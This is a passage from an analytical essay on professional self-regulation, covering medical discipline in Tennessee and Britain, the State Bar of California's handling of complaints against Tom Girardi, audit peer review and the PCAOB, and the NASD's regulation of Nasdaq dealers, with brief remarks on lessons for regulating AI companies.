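The first three rows, in which Britain looks much stricter, leave out the cases that British examiners settle before a hearing. Suppose each system has 100 proven cases and would impose a severe penalty in 56 of them. Tennessee publishes all 100, so its rate is 56 per cent. If the British examiners settle 36 of the 44 milder cases, the tribunals see only 64 cases, and their rate is 87.5 per cent. Nearly the whole gap would then appear even though both systems applied the same standards. The difference for sexual misconduct is harder to explain this way, since examiners ought to send most of those cases to a tribunal, but it is based on only 50 cases across both places.

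Tennessee imposed more than twice as many serious penalties per doctor. Allensworth and Gallagher think Tennessee's doctors probably misbehave more, because American medicine rewards overtreatment and the opioid crisis let doctors profit from prescriptions. They may well be right, and Tennessee's higher rate of complaints is consistent with their view. But patients may complain more readily in one country than the other, and nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either.

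A British case they describe suggests that procedure matters as well as membership. Katy McAllister, a doctor, gave prescription drugs to a friend who died the same night. A court acquitted her of culpable homicide but convicted her of drug offences, and a tribunal suspended her in 2017. When the Council learned that she had supplied more drugs than she had admitted, it brought a new case, and in 2020 a second tribunal applied the published factors and erased her from the register. Six panels dealt with her in all, and doctors had the majority on three. Unlike the panel in Tennessee, the second tribunal had a full record of her past conduct and a written standard to apply.

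### Appeals against leniency

An American doctor can ask a court to overturn a board's penalty. The court can cancel the penalty or send the case back, but it cannot impose a heavier one. A board that dislikes being overruled therefore has a reason to be lenient. For example, if a court would overturn one licence removal in five but no reprimands, the board would be safer issuing a reprimand in any doubtful case.

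In Britain, tribunals that rule on doctors' fitness to practise can now be overruled for leniency as well as harshness. Doctors can appeal, and the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of the health professions, must review every decision. If it thinks a penalty is too light, it can appeal to the High Court. Tribunals may avoid lenient penalties because they expect such an appeal, so the number of appeals the Authority wins may understate its effect.

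In 2018 Tennessee's nursing board found that Christina Collins, a nurse practitioner, had prescribed one patient so many controlled drugs that he would have had to take 51 pills a day. The board put her on probation and ordered more training, but left her free to prescribe. The state's Department of Health challenged the decision in court and got it reversed on procedural grounds. In 2022 a new panel revoked her advanced licence and permanently barred her from prescribing controlled drugs, but let her keep working as a registered nurse.

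## Lawyers: the State Bar of California and Tom Girardi

Researchers can seldom see who influenced a lenient medical board. They know more about the State Bar of California because Tom Girardi's law firm collapsed in late 2020 and a bankruptcy trustee took over its emails and payment records. Girardi won large settlements for injured people, raised money for politicians and reportedly advised governors on whom to appoint as judges. The records showed gifts and money going to people who worked for the Bar, which had never publicly disciplined him.

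### Who handled the complaints

The State Bar is an arm of the California Supreme Court. It licenses more than 250,000 lawyers and investigates about 16,000 complaints a year. The investigators and prosecutors are Bar employees who work under its chief trial counsel. They do this work full time, unlike the doctors on a medical board. They have wide discretion to close a complaint, with or without a private warning letter, and the process stays confidential unless they file charges. If they do, a separate State Bar Court hears the case, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision to suspend or disbar. If the prosecutors have a conflict of interest, the Bar can appoint an outside lawyer to take over.

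A board of thirteen trustees, six of them non-lawyers, oversees the State Bar. Officials now appoint every trustee. Until 2018, California's lawyers elected the lawyer members, so they helped choose the people who supervised the bar's disciplinary prosecutors. Girardi was a leading member of an informal group of prominent Los Angeles lawyers, nicknamed the Breakfast Club, that endorsed candidates. One successful candidate, Howard Miller, worked at Girardi's firm and was president of the board from 2009 to 2010.

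### How the complaints ended

In 2022, the Bar hired the Los Angeles law firm Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg to find out whether Girardi's connections had protected him. The firm's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023) counted 130 complaints against him between 1982 and January 2021. The Bar closed most of them without discipline and some with private discipline. The total number of complaints later reached 205.

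Dozens of the complaints alleged that Girardi had stolen from clients or mishandled money he held for them. In several, Girardi settled a case, received the money and ignored the client's requests for her share. After she complained to the Bar, he paid her, she withdrew the complaint, and the Bar closed the file, often despite clear evidence of a violation. The same thing happened to lawyers who had worked with him and wanted their share of the fees.

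A lawyer risks almost nothing by stealing from clients if the Bar closes a file once he repays the client who complained. Suppose he withholds $100,000 from each of ten clients and two complain. He repays those two, the Bar closes both files, and he still has $800,000 that belongs to the other eight.

In 2021 the Bar asked Alyse Lazar, a lawyer who had once worked for it, to review the closed files. Staff could not find 15 of the 130. According to the State Bar of California, Lazar found numerous complaints among the other 115 that staff had closed without a complete investigation or despite facts that warranted discipline. She thought one case, closed in 2002, should have ended in suspension or disbarment. She found nothing in the files to show that Girardi had improperly influenced anyone. That is weak evidence that he had not, because an employee who closes a case to help a friend is unlikely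 to write down the reason.

### Gifts, jobs and friendships

Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg therefore looked outside the files, interviewing 74 people and collecting more than 950,000 documents. The firm found that at least nine people had ties to Girardi, or accepted gifts, travel or meals from him, while they worked for the Bar or its court or sat on its board.

Thomas Layton, an investigator at the Bar from 1999, was the closest to Girardi. Girardi was godfather to one of Layton's children and employed two others. While Layton worked at the Bar, Girardi's firm paid more than $600,000 to him, his wife and a business they ran. It also gave him a credit card and paid for leased cars. The investigators valued everything the family received at over a million dollars. The Laytons said much of the money was for his wife's consulting, but neither could describe the work in any detail.

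Layton was also useful to Girardi outside the office. One lawyer told the investigators that he had threatened to report Girardi for inflating his costs and was then invited to lunch with him. Layton joined them, and Girardi introduced him as the Bar's head of ethics investigations and falsely claimed that every complaint went through him. The lawyer never complained. Layton testified that he did not believe he had spoken to anyone in the lawyer's position. If the lawyer's account is right, the 130 complaints understate how many people had grounds to complain.

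Murray Greenberg, a prosecutor at the Bar for three decades, accepted concert tickets from Girardi's firm, but he also gave Girardi presents. In 2008 Girardi thanked him for an "extraordinary gift", and a former employee of the firm remembered bottles of wine from Greenberg about twice a year. Kwak's account of cultural capture, in which regulators defer to people of higher status, fits these presents better than bribery, which does not explain why a regulator would buy gifts for a lawyer he regulates. Bar employees went to Girardi's parties and heard judges and politicians praise him. An investigator on the 2002 case got the impression that the Bar was afraid of Girardi.

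### What the documents prove about individuals

The evidence of personal ties is much stronger than the evidence of what those ties changed.

| Person at the Bar | What documents or admissions show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Layton, investigator | He and his family received large payments from Girardi's firm | That he affected the outcome of any complaint about Girardi |
| Murray Greenberg, prosecutor | He took part in closing complaints about Girardi and accepted tickets from his firm | That friendship decided those cases |
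| John Noonen, investigator | The firm had represented him and employed his daughter before he investigated two complaints about Girardi | That these ties explain why he investigated them poorly |
| Joseph Dunn, executive director | He flew on Girardi's plane and approved the dismissal of senior prosecutors | That he dismissed them to help Girardi |

Greenberg refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Noonen said he had no conflict of interest because he had dealt with Girardi only through Layton. The lawyer who worked with Noonen on both complaints knew nothing of his ties and took responsibility for closing the complaints.

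The evidence about Dunn mostly concerns timing. The then chief trial counsel said that Dunn told him in early 2011 to dismiss some of his staff, and that he refused. The chief trial counsel's last day in office was 1 July. Greenberg wrote a memorandum dated 5 July on a complaint about Girardi, which the Bar closed. On 6 July, Dunn and his deputy, Robert Hawley, dismissed four senior prosecutors, two of whom had been pressing for action against Girardi. Dunn testified that he had only approved Hawley's recommendation, and Hawley remembered little. Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg concluded that Dunn was probably behind the dismissals and that there was reason to think Girardi's influence was part of the motive.

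### What they suggest about the institution

The investigators concluded that Girardi's connections "more likely than not" affected how the Bar handled complaints about him. But they counted a case as improperly handled if anyone with a conflict of interest had made a discretionary decision in it, whether or not the decision was right. That rule is sensible for a prosecutor's office, but it does not show what an impartial prosecutor would have done.

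Investigators identified nine cases, about 7 per cent of the 130 complaints, in which the employees involved had a connection to Girardi at some point. Nine is a minimum, because files had gone missing, some witnesses had died and Girardi did not use email. Even if the true number were three times as high, about four in five of the complaints would have ended without public discipline for some other reason.

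Someone outside the Bar's staff made one of the worst decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court formally reprimanded Girardi over a case in which lawyers had misled the court. Under California law, that ruling was conclusive evidence of misconduct. Because Miller was president of the board, the Bar passed the matter to a respected appellate lawyer in private practice, who decided against any further penalty. He later told the investigators that the lawyers had been "humiliated" enough. Greenberg had trained him in the Bar's procedures, but the lawyer said the decision was entirely his own, and the investigators could not conclude that Girardi had influenced it. The decision looks more like a result of the sympathy that Kozinski described among judges.

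The Bar also avoided investigating its own staff. In November 2014 the chief trial counsel reported that Layton was accepting flights, meals and legal representation from Girardi. A lawyer in the Bar's general counsel's office advised against an internal investigation because the chief trial counsel had not substantiated her allegations, although an investigation was meant to do that. Meanwhile Hawley, by then acting executive director, was handling a complaint about Girardi that she had handed off because of her concerns about Layton and Dunn. An outside lawyer was supposed to decide the complaint independently, but Hawley secretly wrote that lawyer's report, which recommended closing the case, and the board agreed.

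Hawley said he had never met Girardi, and the investigators found no connection between them. He may have wanted to spare the Bar embarrassment, or he may just have been in the habit of writing such reports, as he claimed. Either way, the Bar missed a chance to discover Layton's payments six years before the firm collapsed.

### Other lawyers with long records

California's state auditor, who works outside the Bar, found in *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022) that Girardi was not the only lawyer to keep practising despite many complaints, and blamed weak policies. One lawyer drew 165 complaints in seven years, many of which the Bar dismissed outright or closed with private letters, according to the Daily Journal's *State Bar didn't discipline lawyers with many complaints, Auditor finds* (2022). The Bar closed 87 complaints about another lawyer over twenty years,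 according to the ABA Journal's *California bar overlooks patterns of ethical wrongdoing, report says*. The auditor wanted the Bar to set specific criteria for when staff may close a case privately.

Between 2015 and 2020, the length of the Bar's investigations also grew by 56 per cent and its backlog by 87 per cent, according to the Daily Journal's *Auditor criticizes Bar's discipline system but says exam was successful* (2021).

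These audits make it harder to call the Girardi case capture by the legal profession. If lawyers without his connections could also collect scores of complaints and keep their licences, he may not have needed to win influence at the Bar with gifts such as a car. The auditor documented leniency towards several lawyers but attributed it to weak policies, while the Bar's investigators documented Girardi's influence. Lawyers' control of board elections may link the two findings, but nobody has shown that elected trustees wanted weak discipline.

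### The Bar's explanation

At first the Bar refused to release anything about past complaints, citing a confidentiality law. The Los Angeles Times sued, and the Bar eventually released about forty years of disciplinary records, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Bar then condemned what had happened and published Lazar's review and the law firm's report. According to Courthouse News, it also stressed that nobody named in the law firm's report still worked there.

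The Bar partly blamed its wider problems on the performance measure set by state law. Its interim director told Courthouse News in 2021 that the priority should be the cases that do the most harm, rather than the oldest ones. The auditor agreed that the measure needed reform. The Bar's explanation is probably partly right, since a regulator under pressure to clear old cases has a reason to close a file as soon as a client withdraws her complaint. But it does not explain why the Bar failed to investigate reports about its own employee. The departure of those involved also does not address the auditor's findings, which concerned the Bar's policies.

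### Conviction and reform

Another law firm brought Girardi down. In December 2020 Edelson, which had worked with him on a lawsuit over the 2018 Lion Air crash, accused him in court of embezzling the settlement money. A federal judge froze his assets and referred him to prosecutors. The Bar filed disciplinary charges the following March, and the California Supreme Court disbarred him in June 2022 after he failed to respond.

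A jury convicted Girardi of four counts of wire fraud in August 2024. He had taken $15 million from four clients over a decade, according to the ABA Journal's *Disbarred lawyer Tom Girardi attributes $15M client theft to accounting errors*. In June 2025 a judge sentenced him, at 86, to seven years and three months in prison and ordered him to pay $2.3 million in restitution (Fortune, 2025). The conviction established that he stole, but the jury did not have to decide anything about the Bar. If the Bar had disbarred him in 2002, those four clients would probably have hired somebody else.

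Until 2019 the Bar had no strong policy on gifts or outside employment. Since June 2022 it has restricted gifts from lawyers. Its prosecutors and investigators must now check for conflicts of interest throughout a case, and prosecutors who have a conflict can no longer close the case themselves. The Bar also proposed a programme to protect the money that lawyers hold for clients, and its board now regularly reviews the results of random audits of closed cases.

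Random audits alone would not have been enough. An earlier one, in 2011 or 2012, happened to include a complaint about Girardi. The auditor, Lazar, concluded that staff had closed it wrongly and argued for reopening it, but no public discipline followed for another decade. The board's regular review may matter more than the audits themselves, because somebody has to act on what auditors find.

Early evidence on the new safeguards was mixed. In April 2023, ten months after the new conflict rules, the state auditor criticised the Bar for having no formal process to check whether the outside lawyers it used in conflict cases had conflicts themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar External Audits Criticized, Fee Increase Needed* (2023). The Bar has since pursued at least one of Girardi's former colleagues, Robert Finnerty, whose lawyer argued at his disciplinary trial that he was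 taking the blame for Girardi, according to Law360's *Ex-Girardi Atty Hid Firm's Diversion Of Funds, State Bar Says*. Because this case followed a national scandal, it is weak evidence of how the Bar treats a powerful lawyer whom nobody has yet exposed. A better test would be whether the Bar's auditors find fewer wrongly closed files each year.

### A separate regulator in England and Wales

England and Wales tried to prevent this kind of influence with the Legal Services Act 2007, which separated the regulation of lawyers from the work of representing their interests. The Law Society represents solicitors, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates them, and the Legal Services Board oversees the SRA and the other legal regulators.

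The SRA still missed a very large theft at Axiom Ince, a law firm that had grown quickly by taking over others. When the SRA closed the firm in October 2023, about £60 million of clients' money was missing and some 1,400 people lost their jobs, according to the Legal Services Board's *Enforcement action begun against SRA following Axiom Ince review*. The Board commissioned a review from Carson McDowell, a Northern Irish firm that the SRA does not regulate. California's investigators, by contrast, were Los Angeles lawyers who presumably held licences from the body they were investigating.

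The review found that the SRA had not acted "adequately, effectively and efficiently" or taken all the steps it could or should have, according to Scottish Legal News' *Review paints damning picture of English legal regulator*. Legal Futures' *Axiom Ince report* adds that the SRA had moved away from a more prescriptive approach to solicitors' accounts in 2015. The reviewers said the SRA should not let law firms go many years without a visit and should screen acquisitions for risk.

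These headline findings are about poor supervision and don't mention gifts or friendships like those in California. Separating the regulator from the profession can stop lawyers from choosing their regulator, but it does not make the regulator inspect their accounts. In both places, clients' money went missing while the regulator did too little checking of its own. The Bar relied on clients to complain and stopped checking when they stopped complaining, and the SRA did not visit some firms for years.

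The English system did have an oversight body, the Board, that could publicly criticise the regulator and order changes. The Board published its review a year after the firm closed and began enforcement action that would require the SRA to take specific steps. A later assurance review by the Berkeley Partnership found that the SRA still had to embed its reforms and show that they were improving results.

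## Company auditors: from peer review to a public inspector

An auditor checks a company's published accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. The company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which gives the auditor a reason not to upset it. From 1977 to 2002, American audit firms inspected one another. These inspections took place every three years even if nobody had complained, whereas the State Bar of California mostly waited for clients to complain.

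### Why the profession agreed to inspections

In the mid-1970s, several large bankruptcies and reports of companies bribing foreign officials led Congress to hold hearings about auditors. One congressional report proposed government inspections. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the national association of the profession, responded in 1977 with a voluntary programme of peer review. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, reports that too few firms joined and that more frauds came to light in the 1980s. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, threatened to start its own inspections if the profession kept refusing compulsory peer review. The AICPA's members voted against compulsory review once before accepting it in January 1988.

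This fits DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction that a members' body will investigate more when the government might step in. But the members were divided before the vote, with large firms supporting compulsory reviews and small firms opposing them, perhaps because a review cost a small firm more in proportion to its income.

### How a review worked

Any AICPA firm that audited an SEC-registered company had to undergo these reviews. The programme's member firms, about 1,300 in all, audited more than 99 per cent of American companies registered with the SEC, according to *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the GAO, Congress's investigative agency.

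The firm under review could ask the AICPA to appoint a team, use a private association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm itself. *The credibility of self-regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) covers 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. Other audit firms carried out 914 of them, associations 73 and AICPA teams 14. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no pair that had.

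Reviewers looked mainly at the firm's quality controls, such as how it trained staff, decided which clients to accept and kept its auditors independent of them. They interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers, the records that auditors keep of what they checked, but did not repeat the audits. The AICPA also barred them from examining any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, which excluded some of the audits that outsiders most distrusted.

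Firms could also prepare for the visit. In a survey by Russell and Armitage that Löhlein cites, almost half the firms said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewers would see, and most of those firms chose audits unlikely to attract criticism. The firms reported this themselves, so the real figures may be higher.

The reviewers gave the whole firm one opinion, which the AICPA published.

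| Opinion | What the reviewers had found | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 | 45.3% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | 50.6% |
| Modified | Serious weaknesses | 34 | 3.4% |
| Adverse | Very serious weaknesses | 7 | 0.7% |

A weakness counted as significant if there was more than a remote possibility that the firm had broken auditing standards. Reviewers reported at least one significant weakness at more than half the firms, so they did not simply approve every firm. But they gave only one firm in 24 either of the two worst grades. The threshold for an adverse opinion seems to have been high, since five of the six audits examined at one firm that received it were substandard.

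A reviewed firm had to write to the AICPA explaining how it would fix its weaknesses, and could use the letter to dispute the findings. Hilary and Lennox read all the letters, found no disputes, and infer that the weaknesses were real. That is probably right, but reviewers may have left out findings that a firm would have disputed.

### The oversight board and its budget

A separate Public Oversight Board, with five members from outside the profession, oversaw the reviews. The audit firms paid for it through their membership dues. In 1998 the SEC asked for a study of whether audits still protected investors, and the board appointed a panel to conduct it. The panel reported in August 2000 that the board needed more power and independence.

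The AICPA accepted many of the panel's proposals but not the ones that would have reduced its control over the board. The panel wanted the board to set its own budget with "no-strings-attached" funding. Instead, the board's new charter capped its budget at $5.2 million a year. According to GAO, the board said the idea for the cap had come from the AICPA and one or more of the five largest audit firms. The SEC's former chief accountant said the SEC's chairman had accepted the cap to get the firms to agree to a charter at all.

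The cap was more than 50 per cent above the board's regular spending, so it might not have hindered routine work. But special studies had already brought the board's total budget in 2000 to within about $700,000 of the later cap. If the board wanted to investigate something unexpected, it might therefore have needed permission from the profession it was investigating.

The panel also wanted reviewers to treat the board as their main client, so that they would consider the public as well as the firm under review. The AICPA refused, saying that its own committee ran the programme. It also refused to let the board approve appointments to the committee that set auditing standards, though it agreed to consult the board.

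The AICPA was slow to discipline individual auditors. Its ethics staff could not compel anyone to testify, and they put off cases about SEC-registered companies until any lawsuit or government action had ended, usually for two to three years. The investigation then took another 18 months on average, so an auditor accused over a failed audit could wait about four years for a decision. The AICPA's harshest penalty was loss of membership, and only a state board could take away a licence.

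These delays are weaker evidence of capture than the budget cap. The AICPA waited because no law protected the confidentiality of its investigation files, and because it considered it unfair to investigate members who were still being sued. Congress could have provided that legal protection. The budget cap is direct evidence that the profession limited the resources of the people overseeing it, although nobody has shown that the board would have caught more bad audits with a larger budget.

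### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. That December, Deloitte & Touche gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean peer review; both were among the five largest audit firms. Shortly after the review, Andersen admitted that it had shredded documents about its Enron audit, according to *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010).

Deloitte's opinion was about Andersen's system of quality control as a whole, and one disastrous audit does not prove that the system was bad. The rule on lawsuits would also have kept the reviewers from examining the Enron audit once anyone had sued over it. But investors who read the clean opinion on Andersen that December would have learned nothing from it about the Enron audit, which mattered most.

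On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a new body to oversee auditors. The Public Oversight Board complained that he had worked out the plan with the AICPA and the largest firms without consulting it. On 20 January it resolved to disband, and it closed on 1 May. In a final paper, it wrote that some believed the AICPA and several of the largest firms had seen the board as a "shield" for the profession.

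Another of Andersen's clients, the telecommunications company WorldCom, turned out to have committed fraud as well. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act that year, creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB registers the auditors of public companies, sets their standards, inspects them and can punish them. It is legally a private body, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget and rules. A levy on public companies funds it, so audit firms no longer pay for their own oversight.

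The PCAOB employs its inspectors and decides which firms they visit. They inspect a firm every year if it has more than 100 public clients and every three years if it has fewer. Peer review continues under the AICPA, but mainly for audits of private companies.

### Whether peer reviews told clients anything

Critics had dismissed peer review as firms doing each other favors. If they were right, a company choosing an auditor would have had no reason to pay attention to the review opinions. Hilary and Lennox tested this by counting the public clients that each firm gained and lost in the year after its review. They left out cases where the auditor had resigned, because good auditors sometimes drop risky clients.

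| Opinion | Firms with a net gain of clients | Firms with a net loss | Average change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.2% | 6.4% | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 14.0% | 13.8% | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 4.9% | 29.3% | −6.8% |

Two findings by Hilary and Lennox suggest that the opinions gave clients new information about the firms, rather than confirming what they already knew. There was no link between a firm's opinion and its client numbers in the year before the opinion came out. And of the weaknesses that the reviews found, only those that clients could not have noticed on their own predicted a change in clients.

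Most of the firms were small. The typical one had 25 staff and one public client, and only seven, excluding Andersen, were national firms. Of the 41 firms in the last row of the table, 12 lost clients. The study is therefore much better evidence about small audit firms than about those whose failure could disrupt the stock market.

A client's reaction also shows only what the client believed. In *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009) examined whether peer review findings were linked to actual audit quality, using private data from a company that insured audit firms against claims. An insurer's records are a useful check because a claim can arise whether or not a peer reviewer noticed a problem. Löhlein reports that firms with more weaknesses in their reviews had more trouble with lawsuits and malpractice claims. According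 to Lennox and Pittman, firms with unfavourable reviews also tended to have overworked staff and risky clients.

In surveys, however, bankers and audit firms mostly said that nobody paid much attention to peer reviews, and only 28 per cent of companies' audit committees had read them before choosing an auditor. This contradicts Hilary and Lennox less than it seems to. Three-quarters of the firms in their sample had no net change in clients, so a small number of attentive companies could have produced the whole effect.

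None of this shows that the reviewers were strict, because peer reviews could be both informative and lenient. If every reviewer raised every grade by one step, firms deserving an adverse opinion would get a modified one, but clients could still tell most of the better firms from the worse ones and would move accordingly. The small number of modified and adverse opinions is consistent with such leniency.

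Publishing a grade for each firm also gives auditors less reason to hide misconduct to protect a shared reputation, because a good audit firm could use its clean review to win clients from a bad firm. Some small firms did advertise their clean opinions for this purpose.

### Choosing a friendly reviewer

The best evidence of leniency concerns the firms' freedom to choose their reviewers. Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 cases in which a firm had two reviews in a row. Firms were about twice as likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, the two worst grades, as after a better one. They did so in 18 of 26 cases (69 per cent), compared with 283 of 881 (32 per cent).

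Some of those 18 firms may have wanted a more competent reviewer. Lennox and Pittman tried to estimate what opinions the firms would have received if they had made the opposite choice about switching. The estimates suggested that the opinions would have been worse, but the result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Even if firms never gained from switching, a reviewer who feared losing the work would have had a reason to be lenient in the first review.

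Hilary and Lennox also found that reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if they had offices within 50 miles of each other. Their estimates imply that a firm with an even chance of a clean opinion from a non-competitor would have had about a 35 per cent chance from a competitor. Teams that the AICPA appointed were harsher still. A firm with an even chance of a clean opinion from an association's team would have had about a 25 per cent chance from an AICPA team. But there were only 14 AICPA reviews, and the firms had chosen that option themselves, so those firms may have differed from the rest.

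Wallace (1991) found no significant relationship between the type of reviewer and the result. Anantharaman (2012), in *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation*, had a better test because she could compare each firm's peer review with a later PCAOB inspection report on the same firm. Peer reviews tended to be more favorable than the later inspection reports when firms chose their own reviewers, or when the reviewers probably had earlier ties to the firm. This is fairly strong evidence that some reviews were friendly, though a firm's work may have changed between the two visits.

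Reviewers from the same area, however, tended to be more negative than the PCAOB was later. Hilary and Lennox would attribute this to rivalry, since a local reviewer might win clients driven away by a bad opinion. Anantharaman thinks local reviewers also knew more about the firm's kind of work. If this knowledge explained their harshness, competent inspectors should usually have confirmed the weaknesses the reviewers reported. The milder inspection reports are therefore slight evidence for rivalry, unless the firms had fixed the problems by then or the inspectors missed them.

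Assigning each firm a local competitor as its reviewer might have made the AICPA's reviews less lenient, but it would also have given reviewers a motive to exaggerate the firm's faults. Anantharaman also found that reviewers who knew the firm's industry were less likely than other reviewers to give a more favorable opinion than the PCAOB did. Choosing reviewers for their knowledge looks safer than choosing them for their hostility, provided that the firm under review does not choose them.

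### What the PCAOB tells the public

The PCAOB stopped audit firms from choosing their inspectors, but it publishes less about what inspectors find than peer review did. Its public reports list serious defects in individual audits but do not name the companies or give the firm an overall grade. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret if the firm deals with them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within twelve months. Hilary and Lennox asked the PCAOB why, and it told them only that Congress had made the decision.

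Lennox and Pittman repeated the test of client numbers on 545 PCAOB reports issued between 2005 and 2007. Over the following year, 21 per cent of firms with no reported weakness gained clients and 11 per cent lost them. The figures for firms with several weaknesses were 32 and 34 per cent. Large firms have more clients to win or lose, and they also have more reported weaknesses because inspectors examine more of their audits. After allowing for size and other differences, Lennox and Pittman found no significant link between the reports and clients' choices.

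The estimated link was still slightly negative, so the reports may have had a small effect that the study could not detect. But Lennox and Pittman also found that clients had responded mainly to the overall grade and the quality control weaknesses in peer reviews, both of which the PCAOB's reports leave out.

The secrecy gives a firm a reason to fix its problems within twelve months, because doing so avoids embarrassment. The firm may also be more open with an inspector if its admissions will stay private. But clients cannot punish a badly run firm in the meantime, and they may never learn about a problem that the firm fixes in time.

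### Whether the public inspector is stricter

Counting defects does not settle which system was tougher. About 54 per cent of the PCAOB's reports listed at least one defect, and about 55 per cent of the peer reviews that Hilary and Lennox studied listed at least one weakness. The PCAOB's threshold was higher, since it listed an audit only if the auditor had too little evidence for the opinion. But it listed every such audit in its sample, while peer reviewers reported only weaknesses that affected the firm's work in general. Ragothaman found the PCAOB tougher, but Löhlein warns that this result changes completely depending on which peer reviews are compared with the PCAOB's reports.

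The effects of inspections are easier to interpret. In a sample of 316 reports on small audit firms, 22 disclosed that an inspection had led a company to correct its published accounts. Lennox and Pittman also cite a 2007 study by Gunny and Zhang, which found that companies had lower-quality earnings figures when their audit firm's PCAOB report disclosed violations of accounting rules. The study found no such link for peer reviews, which seems at odds with the insurance data.

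The PCAOB seems to have found peer reviews useful. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share fell to 3 per cent in 2005 and to zero in 2006 and 2007. The inspectors apparently went to the worst-rated firms first, and they reported more defects at firms with bad peer reviews. Those firms were also more likely to leave the AICPA's programme.

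Many auditors complain that the inspectors lack the expertise of practising peers. According to Löhlein, one study found individual cases in which inspectors overlooked the riskiest part of an audit or drew the wrong conclusion because they had little experience of the subject. In another, most partners at large firms said that the PCAOB's inspectors understood their methods less well than the firms' own internal reviewers did. The partners have an obvious interest in that view, and firms with reported defects were the most likely to question the inspectors' competence.

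The inspectors are not complete outsiders either. In 2004 they had spent an average of twelve years in public accounting, a kind of background that Kwak associates with cultural capture. An inspector who has worked under the same deadlines may be slow to criticise a shortcut that used to be common. The PCAOB still warns firms before a visit and relies largely on their documents, so a well-prepared firm might hide a problem from inspectors as it could from a peer reviewer.

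Sarbanes–Oxley changed too many things at once for anyone to say which mattered most. Audit firms lost the power to choose their inspectors and stopped paying for their oversight board. The inspectors became full-time employees, the overseer gained legal powers, and the public reports became less informative. Anantharaman's comparison of firms within the old system helps isolate the effect of letting firms choose their reviewers, but the firms that chose their own may have been different from the start.

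A regulator could test the effect of letting firms choose their reviewers by assigning reviewers at random to half the firms and letting the rest choose their own, with the same fees, standards and publication rules for both groups. If the chosen reviewers gave better grades, a second team could re-examine a sample of the same audits without knowing the first result. The same design would suit proposals to audit AI companies, where it is also unsettled who should pick the auditor.

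Congress left companies free to choose their own auditors. Several studies that Lennox and Pittman cite found that companies tend to dismiss an auditor who has qualified an opinion on their accounts. An audit partner may therefore face both an inspector the firm did not choose and a client who can replace the firm the following year.

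## Securities dealers: the NASD and FINRA

Congress took the inspection of auditors away from the profession in 2002, but it has let the firms that trade shares regulate themselves under SEC supervision since 1938. The Maloney Act, passed that year, allowed dealers to form an association that would police its own members, and they organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) succeeded it in 2007 and is the model for one proposal to regulate AI companies.

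### Private rules under a public supervisor

FINRA is a private non-profit company, but federal law requires it to enforce the securities laws as well as its own rules. It oversees about 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 people who work for them. Membership is compulsory in practice, because a firm that FINRA expels cannot stay in the business.

According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), the SEC sets broad policy and FINRA does the daily supervision. Members pay for most of this supervision through fees, some of which rise with trading volume and the industry's revenue. FINRA has to file its rules and any new or changed fees with the SEC, which publishes the proposals for public comment.

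FINRA carried out 970 examinations of member firms in 2025, choosing firms by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations prompted by specific causes. It can fine or expel a firm, bar a person from the industry and order repayment to customers. Members' representatives can sit as judges in some disciplinary cases. A penalised firm can ask the SEC to review the decision. The SEC can also penalise the self-regulator for failing to enforce the rules, as happened to the NASD in 1996.

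### The missing eighths

The NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq, a stock market that opened in 1971 and by the 1990s was the second largest in the United States. Dealers called market makers displayed two prices for a share, a bid at which they would buy it and a higher ask at which they would sell it. The highest bid and the lowest ask among all dealers were the inside quotes, and most small customers traded at those prices. The gap between them, the inside spread, was therefore a cost to customers.

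Share prices then moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, looked at 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. If every quote is a multiple of 25 cents, the inside spread cannot be narrower than 25 cents.

The first three rows of this table come from an example in the SEC's 1996 report on the NASD. The last row adds what would happen if dealer A moved both its prices down by an eighth.

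| Dealer | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 |
| B | $20.25 | $21.00 |
| C | $20.50 | $21.25 |
| A, using odd eighths | $19.875 | $20.625 |

At first the best bid is C's $20.50 and the best ask is A's $20.75, so the inside spread is 25 cents. When A lowers its ask to $20.625, the spread halves to 12.5 cents, and a customer buying 1,000 shares saves $125.

The SEC found that dealers followed an unwritten rule. A dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart, like all three in the table, quoted prices only in even eighths. The pattern held for more than 80 per cent of the main American shares on Nasdaq. Senior traders taught the rule to junior ones, and some called it an "ethic".

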